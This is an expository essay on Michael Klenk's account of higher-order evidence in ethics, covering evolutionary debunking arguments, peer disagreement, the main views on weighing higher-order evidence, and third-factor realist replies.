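# Michael Klenk on higher-order evidence and change in moral view

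## Klenk's account of higher-order evidence in ethics

Higher-order evidence is evidence about one's evidence, or about how well one is able to respond to it. In Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), a medical resident who has diagnosed a patient learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. The news has nothing to do with the patient, but it gives the resident a reason to recheck the diagnosis. Philosophers of knowledge have argued since about 2005 over how such evidence should affect a person's beliefs. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute over whether learning that evolution or culture shaped our moral beliefs should make us less sure of them.

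Michael Klenk tries to bring the two disputes together. According to the University of Technology Nuremberg's page *Prof. Dr. Michael Klenk*, he took his doctorate at Utrecht, then worked mainly at Delft, and has been professor of practical philosophy in Nuremberg since 2026. His *Change in Moral View* is the introduction to *Higher-Order Evidence and Moral Epistemology* (2020), a Routledge volume he edited, with twelve chapters by other philosophers.

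### First-order and higher-order evidence

The running example is a friend who believes that eating meat is wrong. He knows that animals feel pain, he has the intuition that harming sentient beings is wrong, and he finds the arguments in Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* sound. He gains a further reason when he reads in a newspaper that animal farming has a large effect on the climate. All of this is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether the claim is true. Klenk counts moral intuitions as evidence alongside facts about pain, because he takes evidence to be anything that makes a state of affairs more or less probable. First-order evidence can also count against your own view. If you think eating meat is permissible and the friend describes in detail how animals die in factory farms, you may come to share his intuition. You should then weigh it with whatever else you know,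 and you will probably end up less confident.

Suppose the friend now talks about you instead of animals. He might say that you think eating meat is fine only because you grew up among people who nearly all think so, and you never met good evidence to the contrary. Or he might say that natural selection gave you an inhibition against harming humans but not against harming other animals, or that you enjoy steak and rationalise eating it. Klenk calls these genealogical claims, meaning claims about a belief's causes, its grounds or the circumstances in which you formed it. None of them bears directly on whether eating meat is wrong. If they are evidence at all, they are higher-order evidence, because they concern how good your evidence was or how well you handled it.

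The friend can also point out that he has thought the question through carefully and reached the opposite answer. Disagreement is most troubling when it comes from an epistemic peer, a term that philosophers define in two ways. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers when they match each other in intellectual virtues such as honesty and thoroughness and have met the same evidence and arguments. Matheson's *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* defines peers as people in an equally good position on a question, and so equally likely to be right about it. In ethics, two people can be peers by Kelly's definition but not by Matheson's. They may be equally clever and equally well read about animals, yet a callous streak may make one of them less likely to get the answer right.

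### The genealogical schema

Many philosophers have used genealogical claims to build debunking arguments, which aim to show that a belief loses justification because of how people came to hold it. Klenk puts them all into one form, the genealogical schema:

- Empirical premise: the beliefs in some set M have genealogy G (process x caused them, or they arose in environment y, or factor z influenced them).
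- Epistemological premise: if the beliefs in M have genealogy G, rationality requires us to change them in way w.
- Conclusion: rationality requires us to change the beliefs in M in way w.

In the friend's first remark, M is your belief about meat, G is a childhood among meat-eaters, and w is presumably becoming less sure. Some well-known arguments have the same form. Joshua Greene argued in 2008 that characteristically deontological judgements, such as the judgement that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, come from mental processes that are unreliable because they do not work in our present environment. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce each argued in 2006 that the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs rules out moral knowledge if a robust moral realism is true. Moral realism, or objectivism, is the view that some moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks or feels.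 The versions at issue here also take the basic moral truths to be necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise.

Some philosophers have used genealogies to draw conclusions not just about belief but about what we ought to do, or whether there are any moral facts. Klenk thinks the schema can accommodate both. A description of where a belief came from does not by itself yield a moral verdict, so if it affects what we should do, it must first change what we are justified in believing. Likewise, a genealogy can threaten moral facts only by removing our justification for supposing that they exist. The schema also allows confidence to rise or fall. Most writers have wanted w to be a loss of confidence, but it could equally be a gain, for example if you learn that a belief came from somebody with excellent moral judgement.

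### The classification problem

This is only the form of an argument, and much of the philosophical dispute is about the second premise, specifically why a belief's origin should require anyone to change it. Klenk uses the term "classification problem" for the question of whether a given genealogical claim counts as evidence at all.

You can ignore a genealogical claim if you have good reason to think it false. If you read widely on both sides of the question, the friend's story about your sheltered youth need not change your view. You can also ignore some true claims. If you formed your belief about meat on a Tuesday, that fact about its origin should change nothing, because weekdays do not affect the truth of moral beliefs. So a genealogical claim must have some connection to the truth of the belief it is about. Klenk admits that this is close to trivial, but it is hard to say what the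 connection is.

The Tuesday case is more complicated if you work through every Monday night. Then "on a Tuesday" means "without sleep", and the weekday counts as evidence just as the resident's 36 hours do. So whether a genealogical claim is evidence depends not only on its subject matter but also on what else the believer knows.

Klenk lists several candidates for the connection in the case of moral beliefs, but does not choose among them in the chapter. An evolutionary origin might be evidence that the beliefs are mostly false, or that the process behind them is unreliable. It might also show that they lack sensitivity (if the claim were false, you would not believe it) or safety (you could not easily have been wrong). He also reports that some philosophers accept a condition of this kind but deny that any known genealogy shows that moral beliefs violate it.

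### Undermining and higher-order defeat

Philosophers call the loss of justification "defeat". The most obvious kind comes from evidence that a belief is false. Undermining defeat, also called undercutting, casts doubt on the link between a belief and its grounds but leaves open whether the belief is true. In Klenk's example, you visit a factory and see wedges on a conveyor belt that look red, so you believe they are red. Then the foreperson tells you that red light is shining on them. They may still be red, but you can no longer go by how they look. This doesn't suggest that you reasoned badly before, because conditions seemed normal and it is right to trust your eyes in normal conditions.

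Christensen gives a contrasting example. You are told to suppose that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and you correctly conclude that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell you that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without noticing any impairment. Your confidence should drop, even if you happen to belong to the 20% whom the drug does not affect. But this example has no counterpart to the red light, because the premises still entail your answer. The news suggests instead that the support you thought you saw was never there.

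Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, calls this the retrospective aspect of higher-order defeat, in which you get evidence that your belief was unjustified from the start. Another difference is that the drug in your coffee gives you a reason to doubt your answer but gives none to a friend who solved the same puzzle sober. Christensen also describes a scientist who will read an experimental result on Monday. On Sunday she can be confident that if the result is positive, her hypothesis is true, even supposing that somebody will slip her a reason-distorting drug at breakfast. Yet if she learns on Monday both that the result is positive and that she was drugged, she should not be confident. An ordinary underminer, such as a power surge that throws off the instrument, creates no such mismatch, because she can see on Sunday that a reading from a broken instrument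 would be weak evidence.

This matters to Klenk because ordinary undermining may not explain why you should ever come to doubt a necessary truth, such as a theorem. If you have worked out a proof competently, it supports the theorem in all circumstances, so nothing like a red light could remove that support. Higher-order evidence can explain the doubt, since it casts doubt on whether you had a proof at all. Klenk thinks the same is true of basic moral truths, if they are necessary.

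That last step is hasty, because a truth can be necessary even though your grounds for believing it can be undermined like any others. Someone who believes a theorem because a teacher told her can find out that the teacher makes things up. Moral intuitions seem more like the teacher's word than like a proof, so ordinary underminers may well apply to them. Two contributors to the volume, Olle Risberg and Folke Tersman, go further and deny that higher-order evidence works differently from ordinary underminers.

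### The accounting problem and four responses to it

Once the classification problem is solved and a piece of news counts as higher-order evidence, a person still has to decide what it and their first-order evidence support together. Klenk calls this the accounting problem, or in places the allocation problem, and explains it with Watson and Holmes. Watson correctly infers from a bloody knife and other clues that the butler committed the murder. Holmes, the best investigator there is, tells him that he reasoned irrationally. If Watson ignores Holmes, he ignores part of his evidence and looks dogmatic. If he lets Holmes's testimony override the clues, he ignores a different part of his evidence, and in this case he gives up a rational belief because of misleading higher-order evidence, since his reasoning was in fact fine. If he strikes a balance between the two, he seems to give neither its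 full weight.

Numbers make the options easier to compare. The following illustration is not Klenk's. You are 0.9 confident, on a scale from 0 to 1, that eating meat is permissible. You then learn from a source you trust that people with your upbringing judge questions of this kind correctly 60% of the time, and you know nothing else that bears on your reliability. (How anyone could establish such a figure without already knowing the moral answers is a fair question, and the self-defeat objection to debunking turns on it. Grant the figure for now.)

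On the conciliatory view, you should become less confident both in the claim and that your evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* includes a precise version, Roger White's Calibration Rule: if you draw a conclusion from some evidence, your confidence in the conclusion should equal your expected reliability about it prior to your own reasoning on the question. Your expected reliability is 0.6, so your confidence should drop from 0.9 to 0.6.

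The word "prior" reflects the independence principle, which says that when your reasoning for a claim is challenged, you must assess the challenge without relying on that reasoning. Otherwise you could argue that eating meat is permissible, that you judged it permissible, and that this is therefore one of the questions that people like you get right. Somebody who had got the question wrong could argue the same way and feel just as sure. Christensen observes that this reasoning begs the question without being circular in either of the familiar ways, since no premise presupposes the conclusion and the rules of inference are sound whether or not the reasoner is impaired. He takes this as a sign that higher-order evidence calls for a special provision. Klenk points out that a realist who answers debunkers with further assumptions about what is morally true violates a variant of the independence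 principle.

On a strong version of the principle, you must revise your belief to the extent that you lack good independent reason to trust yourself. On a weaker version, you must revise it only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Katia Vavova and David Christensen both argue, in work covered by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the strong version leads to scepticism and the weaker one avoids it. The difference is very large in ethics because, once you set aside all your moral beliefs, you have hardly anything left with which to argue that your moral judgement is good.

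The conciliatory view has problems of its own. In the illustration, anyone with your upbringing who drew your conclusion ends up at 0.6, however strong or weak their evidence about meat was. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, presses this point against the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should split the difference. He imagines two peers whose evidence supports a hypothesis only to degree 0.3. Both misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. After comparing notes they settle on 0.8, which the equal weight view now counts as reasonable. It is hard to believe that averaging two mistaken opinions can produce a reasonable one. The conciliatory view may also undermine itself. Able philosophers reject it, so its defenders have higher-order evidence against it and, by their own standard, should become less sure of it.

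On the steadfast view, you stay at 0.9 and remain confident that your evidence supports 0.9. The argument for it is that what you learned about your upbringing has no bearing on animals or harm, so your original evidence still supports whatever it supported before. The view also keeps your opinions consistent with one another. But it looks badly dogmatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. If she heads out over the ocean with a plane full of passengers, few people would excuse her just because her calculation was correct.

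Kelly thinks that both views are too simple. On his total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the first-order and the higher-order evidence, and on how strong each is in the case at hand. He imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, all of whom declare it unsound. Even though the proof is good, she should lose some confidence after the first colleague's verdict, but not very much, because a proof that she correctly recognises as one is about as strong as evidence gets. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions make up a larger share of her evidence, and with enough of them the original evidence hardly counts.

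In the illustration, this means you should end up somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, provided that your evidence did support 0.9. Kelly offers no formula for the exact number, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for a general answer about which kind of evidence counts for more. If your evidence supported only 0.3 and you misread it, you should probably end up below 0.6. So two people who report the same 0.9 and hear the same news may have to move to quite different numbers. Neither can tell which number is right for her without knowing whether she read her evidence correctly, and the news gives her reason to doubt that she did. Klenk cites a related complaint from Marco Tiozzo, another contributor, that a compromise between two bodies of evidence seems to give neither the weight it deserves.

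On all three views so far, what you should believe about a claim is closely tied to what you should believe about your evidence for it. Defenders of level-splitting deny this. They say you should stay 0.9 confident in the claim about meat even while you doubt that your evidence supports 0.9. Each piece of evidence then affects the beliefs it is directly about, and misleading higher-order evidence does less harm. If you hold a correct moral view on a friend's word and a plausible stranger falsely tells you that the friend is a liar, you can keep the view. Klenk sees why this would interest people in the debunking debate, since our moral beliefs could stay justified even after we learned that their grounds were bad.

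Lasonen-Aarnio argues for such a position with a puzzle about rules. Suppose a correct rule requires you to believe something on your evidence, and higher-order evidence then seems to require you to suspend judgement. You could write an exception into the rule, but you might then get misleading evidence that you had misapplied the amended rule, and the conflict would return. Ranking the rules leads to the same problem at the next level up. She also considers a single master rule that covers every situation, and the idea that people in these cases face real dilemmas. She finds problems with both and concludes that a belief can be rational even when you have what looks like strong evidence that it is not.

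Level-splitting leads to beliefs of the form "p, but my evidence does not support p". Philosophers call such beliefs akratic, after the Greek word for weakness of will, and most think they are irrational. The problem gets worse over many judgments. Suppose you judge ten moral questions and remain 0.9 confident in each answer, while accepting that people like you get 60% of them right. Given your confidence, you should expect to have got nine right. You could then cite this record as evidence that the 60% figure does not apply to you, without having checked any of your answers. Sophie Horowitz uses this kind of bootstrapping to argue against level-splitting.

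Still, akratic beliefs may not always be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points to 20 minutes past. Chloe cannot read it exactly, so she should be most confident in 20, with some confidence left over for 19 and 21. But if the hand is really at 19 or 21, her confidence in 20 is higher than her evidence warrants. She can work this out, so she knows that her confidence in 20 may well be too high and cannot be too low. Several philosophers conclude that it is rational for her to leave it unchanged. The clock is a special case, however, because Chloe can predict that the rational opinion will differ from the truth. News that your upbringing produces poor moral judges gives you no reason to expect that. If your evidence about meat is worse than you thought, you have reason to think you are more likely to be wrong about meat.

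## Evolution, hypothetical disagreement and defences that assume moral truths

Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, rejects several arguments that an evolutionary origin counts against a moral belief, namely those based on the claims that evolved moral beliefs lack sensitivity, lack safety or are true only by accident. He thinks one argument survives, which appeals to disagreement. Had our species evolved under other conditions, we would have formed moral beliefs by the same means and arrived at different ones. Charles Darwin gave the best-known illustration in *The Descent of Man*. If people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

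Bogardus argues that disagreement with these bee-people matters even though they are hypothetical. If your thermometer reads 70 degrees and mine reads 80, and neither of us has any independent reason to favour one over the other, it would be arbitrary for you to trust yours because it is yours. He thinks the same holds if my thermometer doesn't exist, provided that yours could easily have read 80 in the same room. Natural selection gave us our moral faculty because it was useful, whether or not it led to true beliefs, so it is unclear whether we are better placed than the people we might easily have been. He concludes that we cannot claim moral knowledge unless we can see some moral truths directly, without relying on gut feelings or similar states.

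Andreas Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2016), he proposes that if the arbitrary origin of a belief ever defeats it, this is because of disagreement. In *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* (2017), he adds that we trust our own moral intuitions without positive evidence that they are reliable, so we must extend the same trust to other people's. He concludes that when two people's intuitions simply conflict, both should suspend judgement.

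Klenk's *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* (2018) argues against what he calls the disagreement view. On this view, evolutionary explanations of morality reveal possible disagreement that defeats all our moral beliefs, as objectivists understand them. It matters that the view covers all moral beliefs, because objectivists can accept the defeat of some.

### Klenk's dilemma

Klenk concedes a good deal at the outset. He accepts for the sake of argument that peers who disagree should become less confident, that merely possible disagreement can matter, and that some version of the independence principle is correct. He then argues as follows:

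- Hypothetical disagreement about a claim matters only if the two sides are epistemic peers on it.
- In nearby scenarios, evolution gives us no reason to expect disagreement about the moral beliefs that objectivists need to defend.
- In remote scenarios, evolution gives us no reason to expect disagreement with peers.
- So evolution does not reveal any hypothetical disagreement that matters.

Klenk requires the possible dissenters to be peers because possible disagreement would otherwise undermine all belief. Suppose two experts disagree and then find independent evidence that settles the question. If any possible dissenter counted, they would have to consider a possible third expert who rejects that evidence, then a fourth who rejects whatever answers the third, and so on. Limiting the dissenters to peers at least slows this regress.

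### Nearby scenarios

Klenk thinks objectivists need to defend only a set of basic platitudes, not everything that people believe about morality, which includes food taboos and plain prejudice. His examples, taken from other philosophers, are that survival is at least somewhat good, that pain is usually bad, and that we have rights because we are reflective beings. Each links something that plausibly mattered in evolution to a "thin" moral concept, such as "good", that evaluates without describing. Scenarios count as nearby if the people in them resemble members of some society on the ethnographic record. He says that every society on that record accepts the platitudes, so the people in nearby scenarios would accept them too.

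Klenk relies mainly on evidence from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), which he cited before it appeared in print. They tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, bravery, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. They searched 3,460 paragraphs of ethnography on 60 societies and found 962 cases in which a source presented one of these behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of them, the source presented it as good. In the exception, the Chuuk of Micronesia could admire openly stealing from others because it showed dominance, though seven other passages showed that they approved of respecting property.

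This is impressive, but it supports less than Klenk needs. On average the sources covered only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society, so the study found no counterexamples, but it did not show that all 60 societies approve of all seven. The coding rules also made approval easy to find, since a mere mention of "property rights" counted. The coders often disagreed at first about whether a paragraph contained relevant evidence, but never about whether the evidence was positive or negative. More importantly, we can infer little from praise for helping your own group about whether people think a stranger's pain is bad, and nothing in the study bears on whether we have rights because we are reflective.

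The definition of "nearby" is also a problem. If the platitudes are whatever all known societies accept, and a scenario is nearby only if its people resemble a known society, then agreement in nearby scenarios almost follows from the definitions. Bogardus instead calls a scenario near if things could easily have gone that way. The 60 societies all belong to one species with one evolutionary past, so comparing them shows how much morality varies across cultures. It does not show what morality would have been like if evolution had gone differently, which is what Bogardus asks.

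Klenk could reply that any social species has to solve the same problems of cooperation. In *Third factor explanations and disagreement in metaethics* (2018), he suggests, citing evolutionary game theory, that belief in the goodness of cooperation would be stable across nearby evolutionary paths. That may well be right, but Darwin's bees also cooperate and still kill their brothers, so species that agree about the goodness of cooperation could still disagree about when killing is wrong.

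### Remote scenarios

Klenk grants that imagined creatures like the bee-people would probably reject some of the platitudes, but he claims that they would not be our peers in either of the usual senses. He attributes the narrow sense (equal evidence, equally well handled) to Bogardus and the broad sense (equally likely to be right) to Mogensen.

For the narrow conception, Klenk compares the forces that shaped each side's moral intuitions with the moral beliefs each side ends up with. The possibilities are these:

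| Forces shaping intuitions | Moral beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Agreement |
| Different | Same | Agreement |
| Same | Different | Evolution does not predict this, or the two sides mean different things by moral words |
| Different | Different | Real disagreement, but based on different evidence |

If the same evolutionary forces led to different moral beliefs, those beliefs would seem to be the product of a random process. The disagreement view assumes instead that changing the evolutionary environment changes the intuitions and thereby the beliefs. It needs this assumption because objectivists could otherwise say that some moral beliefs are free of evolutionary influence. So if creatures with our history seemed to disagree with us, the best explanation might be that we were talking past each other.

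Evolutionary theory would predict that different forces lead to different beliefs. Klenk imagines creatures whose fitness increases when they sacrifice their children, and who feel a warm glow at the thought of doing so. We really do disagree with them, but they are not our peers by the narrow definition, because intuitions are part of the evidence for moral beliefs and theirs differ from ours.

As a referee pointed out to Klenk, this argument proves too much, because it implies that two expert mathematicians with opposite hunches about an unproved conjecture are not peers either. Klenk replies that this is a problem for the narrow conception, and moves on to the broad one. But it is doubtful that Bogardus ever held the narrow conception in the form that Klenk uses. The owners of the two thermometers have different evidence, since one has a reading of 70 and the other 80, and the trouble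 arises because the readings seem equally good.

The broad conception is therefore the more important test. Klenk begins with total disagreement and invents a species, *Homo sapiens peregrinus* ("the strange man"), that rejects all the platitudes. Its members don't even think that pain is bad or survival good. He contrasts them with Neanderthals, who plausibly valued survival and thought it good to look after their families. That common ground gives us some reason to trust Neanderthals' moral intuitions by default, despite the 30,000 years between us. We have no common ground with *peregrinus*, so we would need some other reason to think they are as likely to be right as we are.

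Klenk considers two reasons to treat *peregrinus* as our peers. The first is that they might be as clever as we are, but cleverness in one field does not carry over to another. Being good at chess, for example, does not qualify someone for an ethics committee. The second is that they might form moral beliefs as we do, by relying on intuition. Klenk doubts that we could establish this. If a friend says you owe $444 for a lunch that cost less than $100, you should suspect a joke rather than a slip in arithmetic, because the answer is too far off for her to have used your method. When the answers differ completely, he thinks we should conclude that the methods differ, or at best withhold judgement. Either way, we have no reason to go on treating *peregrinus* as peers.

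### Demoting peers for disagreeing

This is hard to square with the independence principle that Klenk grants. If *peregrinus* dispute all the platitudes, the principle requires us to set the platitudes aside while we work out who is more reliable. We are then left with the fact that two species disagree completely, which counts against them no more than against us. Yet Klenk says that we have to presuppose some standard for getting moral matters right, and that we had reasonable grounds for the platitudes before the disagreement came up. A *peregrinus* philosopher could demote us in the same way. The lunch bill case doesn't help, because there you know without doing the division that your share can't be larger than the bill, which gives you an independent reason to dismiss your friend's answer.

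One better way to defend Klenk's conclusion is to adopt the weaker version of the independence principle. Once we set aside everything moral, we have no reason to think *peregrinus* are reliable, so their dissent gives us little reason to think we are wrong. The stronger version would still require us to revise our views, because we would have no independent reason to trust ourselves either. The choice between the versions also bears on Klenk's first premise. Bogardus explicitly does not rely on the claim that the two sides are peers, and says it is enough that we can't tell whether we are better placed. Klenk's fallback position, that we should withhold judgement about whether *peregrinus* use our method, comes close to conceding this. So the dispute depends on whether uncertainty about our own reliability is enough for defeat, which peerhood does not settle.

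Klenk gives the other defence in the companion paper. He points out that we can count *peregrinus* as dissenting moral judges only if we recognise their rules as moral rules. Nobody has found a purely formal test for this, so we probably need some agreement in content. This argument satisfies independence because it does not depend on our moral beliefs being true, only on the claim that we could not recognise a code as a morality if it had nothing in common with ours.

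### Adding up partial disagreements

Other evolutionary paths would more plausibly have left us with some of the platitudes and not others. Klenk accepts that creatures who had evolved this way might be peers on the broad conception. But their disagreement would cast doubt only on the disputed beliefs. To extend that doubt, a debunker would need the principle that disagreement about one claim of a certain type makes all claims of that type suspect. Physicists disagree radically about some questions, but nobody concludes that all of physics is unjustified.

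A debunker could instead divide the platitudes into two sets, A and B, and combine several species. One species accepts A and rejects B, while another, *Homo sapiens cerritulus* ("the mad man"), accepts B and rejects A. Every platitude then has a possible peer who disputes it, even though no single species disputes them all.

Klenk replies that the platitudes are ecologically linked. A species that rejected A would live in a world very different from ours, so it would probably also reject much of B. He adds that agreeing with us about some platitudes is necessary for peerhood but may not be sufficient. He does not claim that this reply is conclusive, and allows that someone might still describe a biologically possible set of species that avoids this problem.

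The ecological point may show that rejecting one platitude makes rejecting others more likely, but the debunker can choose from any number of possible species and needs only a few with the right pattern of disagreement. The bee-people seem to disagree with us only in part, since they could value the survival of the hive while approving of fratricide. A better reply may be that if possible dissenters count, possible supporters should count too. In the example, *peregrinus*-like creatures agree with us about A and *cerritulus* agrees with us about B, so two of the three parties accept each platitude. It is then no longer obvious that anyone should suspend judgement. The debunker would need to say how many species evolution might have produced on each side, which nobody knows.

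### Third-factor explanations

Most of the debate about evolution and moral realism concerns a different challenge, which is to explain why our moral beliefs would be reliable if moral facts had no influence on them. The most popular realist answer is a third-factor explanation. David Enoch's version assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Creatures that favoured what helped them survive left more descendants, which explains why we tend to think such things good. If survival really is good, those beliefs are largely true. The moral facts and the beliefs are both connected to survival, though neither produced the other. Philosophers call the assumed moral truth a bridge principle, because it links a natural feature to a moral one.

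Critics object that this begs the question, since the bridge principle comes from the faculty whose reliability is in question. Realists answer that explaining a faculty's reliability always involves using that faculty, as when you have to do some mathematics to check whether you are good at it.

In 2016, Andrew Moon tried to find a version of the response that does not beg the question. He imagines a pill called XX that destroys the cognitive reliability of 95% of the people who take it. If you take it, you normally get a reason to distrust all your beliefs. But suppose a trustworthy scientist told you beforehand that you are among the immune 5%. Moon thinks you then never get that reason, even though you rely on your own mind to remember what the scientist said. He left open whether moral realists have anything comparable to this "defeater-deflector".

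Klenk's *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (2017) concludes that they don't. He first questions the pill case. Anton is immune and remembers the scientist telling him so. Bert is not immune, but the pill has given him an equally vivid false memory of the same conversation. Neither can tell from the inside which of them he is. So Klenk thinks that Anton's memory protects him only if externalism about defeaters is true, meaning that facts beyond a person's awareness can settle whether he has a defeater. This is debatable, because Anton knew before he swallowed the pill that it could not harm him, and it would be strange if swallowing something harmless made him lose this knowledge.

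The comparison with morality is more damaging to realists. We can't simply appeal to moral experts, because evolution shaped everyone's moral faculty, whereas the scientist has not taken the pill. The scientist's assurance also came before the pill, but evolution has affected our moral beliefs for as long as we have had them. Klenk argues that the pill is harder to deal with than a threat to a single faculty because it threatens every faculty at once. If a pill affects only your colour vision, you can still rely on your memory that a friend told you you were immune. By analogy, realists would need evidence from outside morality that their moral faculty is reliable.

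Klenk thinks that evolutionary facts about our moral beliefs are compatible with moral realism but do not confirm it. Our ancestors' perceptual beliefs probably had to be mostly true to be useful, but he does not think the same goes for their moral beliefs. Caring for your children spreads your genes whether or not you are right that you ought to care for them. Believing that morality is objective might also make you a more dependable partner, because you won't cheat even when nobody is watching, but this belief too would be useful even if it were false.

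This argument assumes that evolution gives us a defeater as serious as the pill, which Klenk acknowledges realists may deny. He also holds realists to a stricter standard here than he does a year later. In 2017 they need evidence from outside morality to defend their moral faculty, while in the case of *peregrinus* they may use the platitudes to dismiss a challenge to those same platitudes. The starting assumptions differ, since in 2017 he assumes there is a defeater, but a debunker could reasonably ask realists to meet the 2017 standard in both cases.

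### Tersman's challenge

Folke Tersman accepts that third-factor explanations might work, but argued in 2017 that disagreement limits them. The moral beliefs a realist wants to vindicate must support the bridge principle and be varied and rich, not just a few platitudes. The realist must also be able to explain what went wrong when people disagree even though their beliefs have the same evolutionary source. So a third-factor explanation is plausible only if a varied and rich set of moral claims is free of radical disagreement, which is disagreement that we can't attribute to faulty thinking or misunderstanding.

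Klenk replies that the first requirement is impossible to violate. The beliefs that jointly support a bridge principle have to be consistent, and people who all accept a consistent set of claims can't disagree about those claims. This is true but doesn't address the threat, which comes from people who reject some of the claims. Klenk does consider rival sets of moral beliefs, such as a utilitarian set and a deontological one. If they overlap, he says, realists can defend the overlap. If they don't, and we have no legitimate way to choose between them, then moral beliefs were never justified and evolution adds nothing to the problem.

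He also argues that realists can ignore disagreement about beliefs they do not want to defend. For example, the same concern for survival might lead people in polar regions to approve of killing elderly relatives and people elsewhere to condemn it. A realist can say that the evolutionary process is generally reliable and that one of these beliefs is mistaken.

Klenk's remaining reply, again citing Curry and colleagues, is that people do agree about a good deal. But the smaller and safer the set of shared beliefs, the less it meets Tersman's demand for variety. Klenk recognises this tension, and mentions Carol Rovane's view that objectivism is interesting only if it vindicates a significant part of our moral discourse. The friend from the earlier example cannot work out whether eating meat is wrong from the shared belief that survival is somewhat good.

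Finally, Klenk considers the rejoinder that moral disagreement may be higher-order evidence that we are bad at forming moral beliefs in general. If so, we should set aside our support for the bridge principle, including our intuitions, and ask how likely we were to pick the right principle. Klenk answers that debunkers grant at the start that some moral beliefs are justified, and then try to show that evolution takes the justification away. If they set aside all moral beliefs at once, they withdraw this concession and their challenge becomes general moral scepticism. He thinks higher-order evidence fails as a separate kind of challenge when it targets a whole domain and leaves no other beliefs with which to answer it.

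The same restriction would excuse his use of the platitudes against *peregrinus*, though he would then have to limit the independence principle instead of granting it. However, general sceptics need no particular discovery to make their case, whereas debunkers point to a fact about where our intuitions came from. We would have to take that fact into account if it concerned only our intuitions about animals, so it is odd that, under the restriction, it should count for less because it concerns all our moral intuitions.

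## When learning the origin of a moral belief undermines it

A debunker who targets all moral beliefs has to explain why their origin should make us give them up. The simplest answer is that beliefs with that origin are likely to be mistaken. Vavova argues in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that nobody can show this without relying on some moral beliefs.

Showing that a moral belief has an evolutionary origin is not enough to undermine it, because evolution also shaped our perceptual beliefs, and true perceptual beliefs were generally the useful ones. So the debunker also needs the premise that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones, which Vavova calls Gap. Most of us accept Gap. For example, we don't think we have a duty to have as many babies as possible, even if that would maximise our fitness. But this is a moral opinion. If the debunker may use moral opinions,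 we may use them too, to give a third-factor explanation of why evolution led us to true beliefs about pain and survival, and we can correct our other moral beliefs from there. If nobody may use moral opinions, then for all we know morality requires exactly what is adaptive, and we have no grounds for Gap.

Vavova considers a counterexample in which someone who knows nothing about US politics tries to find out who the 19th president was by drawing a name from a hat that contains all 45. This person can tell that she has only about a 2% chance of being right, apparently without assuming anything about presidents. Vavova replies that the person does assume that the slip she draws has no connection with who held the office. The debunker needs to show that evolution likewise has no connection with moral truth, and can't do so without saying what morality is about.

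The debunker could answer that she assumes our moral beliefs only to show that they undermine themselves. If a witness testifies that he often lies, we have reason to distrust him, even though our evidence is his own word. But our moral beliefs imply only that evolution gave us true beliefs about pain and perhaps false ones about how much strangers matter, which is a reason to revise some of them. Vavova claims to have shown only that the debunker has given us no reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, not that they are reliable.

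### The Benacerraf–Field problem

The challenge that third-factor explanations are meant to meet has an older counterpart in mathematics. Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field asked how mathematicians' beliefs could reliably match mathematical facts that do not depend on us and cause nothing. Many moral realists think that moral facts are like this too. In *Old Wine in New Bottles*, Klenk (2017) argues that Sharon Street's evolutionary argument depends on this older problem. The difficulty comes from what realists say moral facts are like, and it would be the same if our moral beliefs had some other cause. Klenk adds that a debunker who tries to give evolution an essential role ends up with an argument that either defeats itself or applies to only some moral beliefs. In Vavova's dilemma, for example, a debunker who uses a moral premise against all moral beliefs also attacks that premise, but if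 she exempts it, her argument no longer applies to all moral beliefs.

In *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, Hopster (2018) replies that Street's argument does need evolution. Street asks realists whether the moral truths are related to the evolutionary forces that shaped our moral judgements. If they are not, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our judgements to be mostly true. If they are, realists have to say that our ancestors reproduced more successfully because they recognised moral truths. Street thinks it is better science to say that tendencies such as the urge to protect one's children spread because they led to useful behaviour. Which explanation is better is partly an empirical question.

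Hopster is right about this part of Street's argument, but it matters only against some realists. Realists who think that moral facts cause nothing already can't easily say that our ancestors tracked them, so biology adds little to the case against them. It adds more to the case against realists who think that moral facts have effects, though even there the explanation of our judgements need not be evolutionary. Street herself writes that "the dilemma at hand is not distinctly Darwinian", because any causal influence on our judgements could take the place of natural selection.

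### Why thinking a belief defeated is not enough

People who read debunking arguments sometimes lose confidence in their moral beliefs. Klenk (2019), in *Objectivist conditions for defeat and evolutionary debunking arguments*, argues that this loss of confidence is not enough to defeat those beliefs. If it were, debunkers could defeat moral beliefs just by persuading people that their arguments worked.

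*Survival of Defeat*, Klenk's doctoral thesis (2018), gives an earlier version of the argument. On a subjectivist account, a piece of news defeats your belief if you believe it does, whereas on an objectivist account you can be wrong about whether it does.

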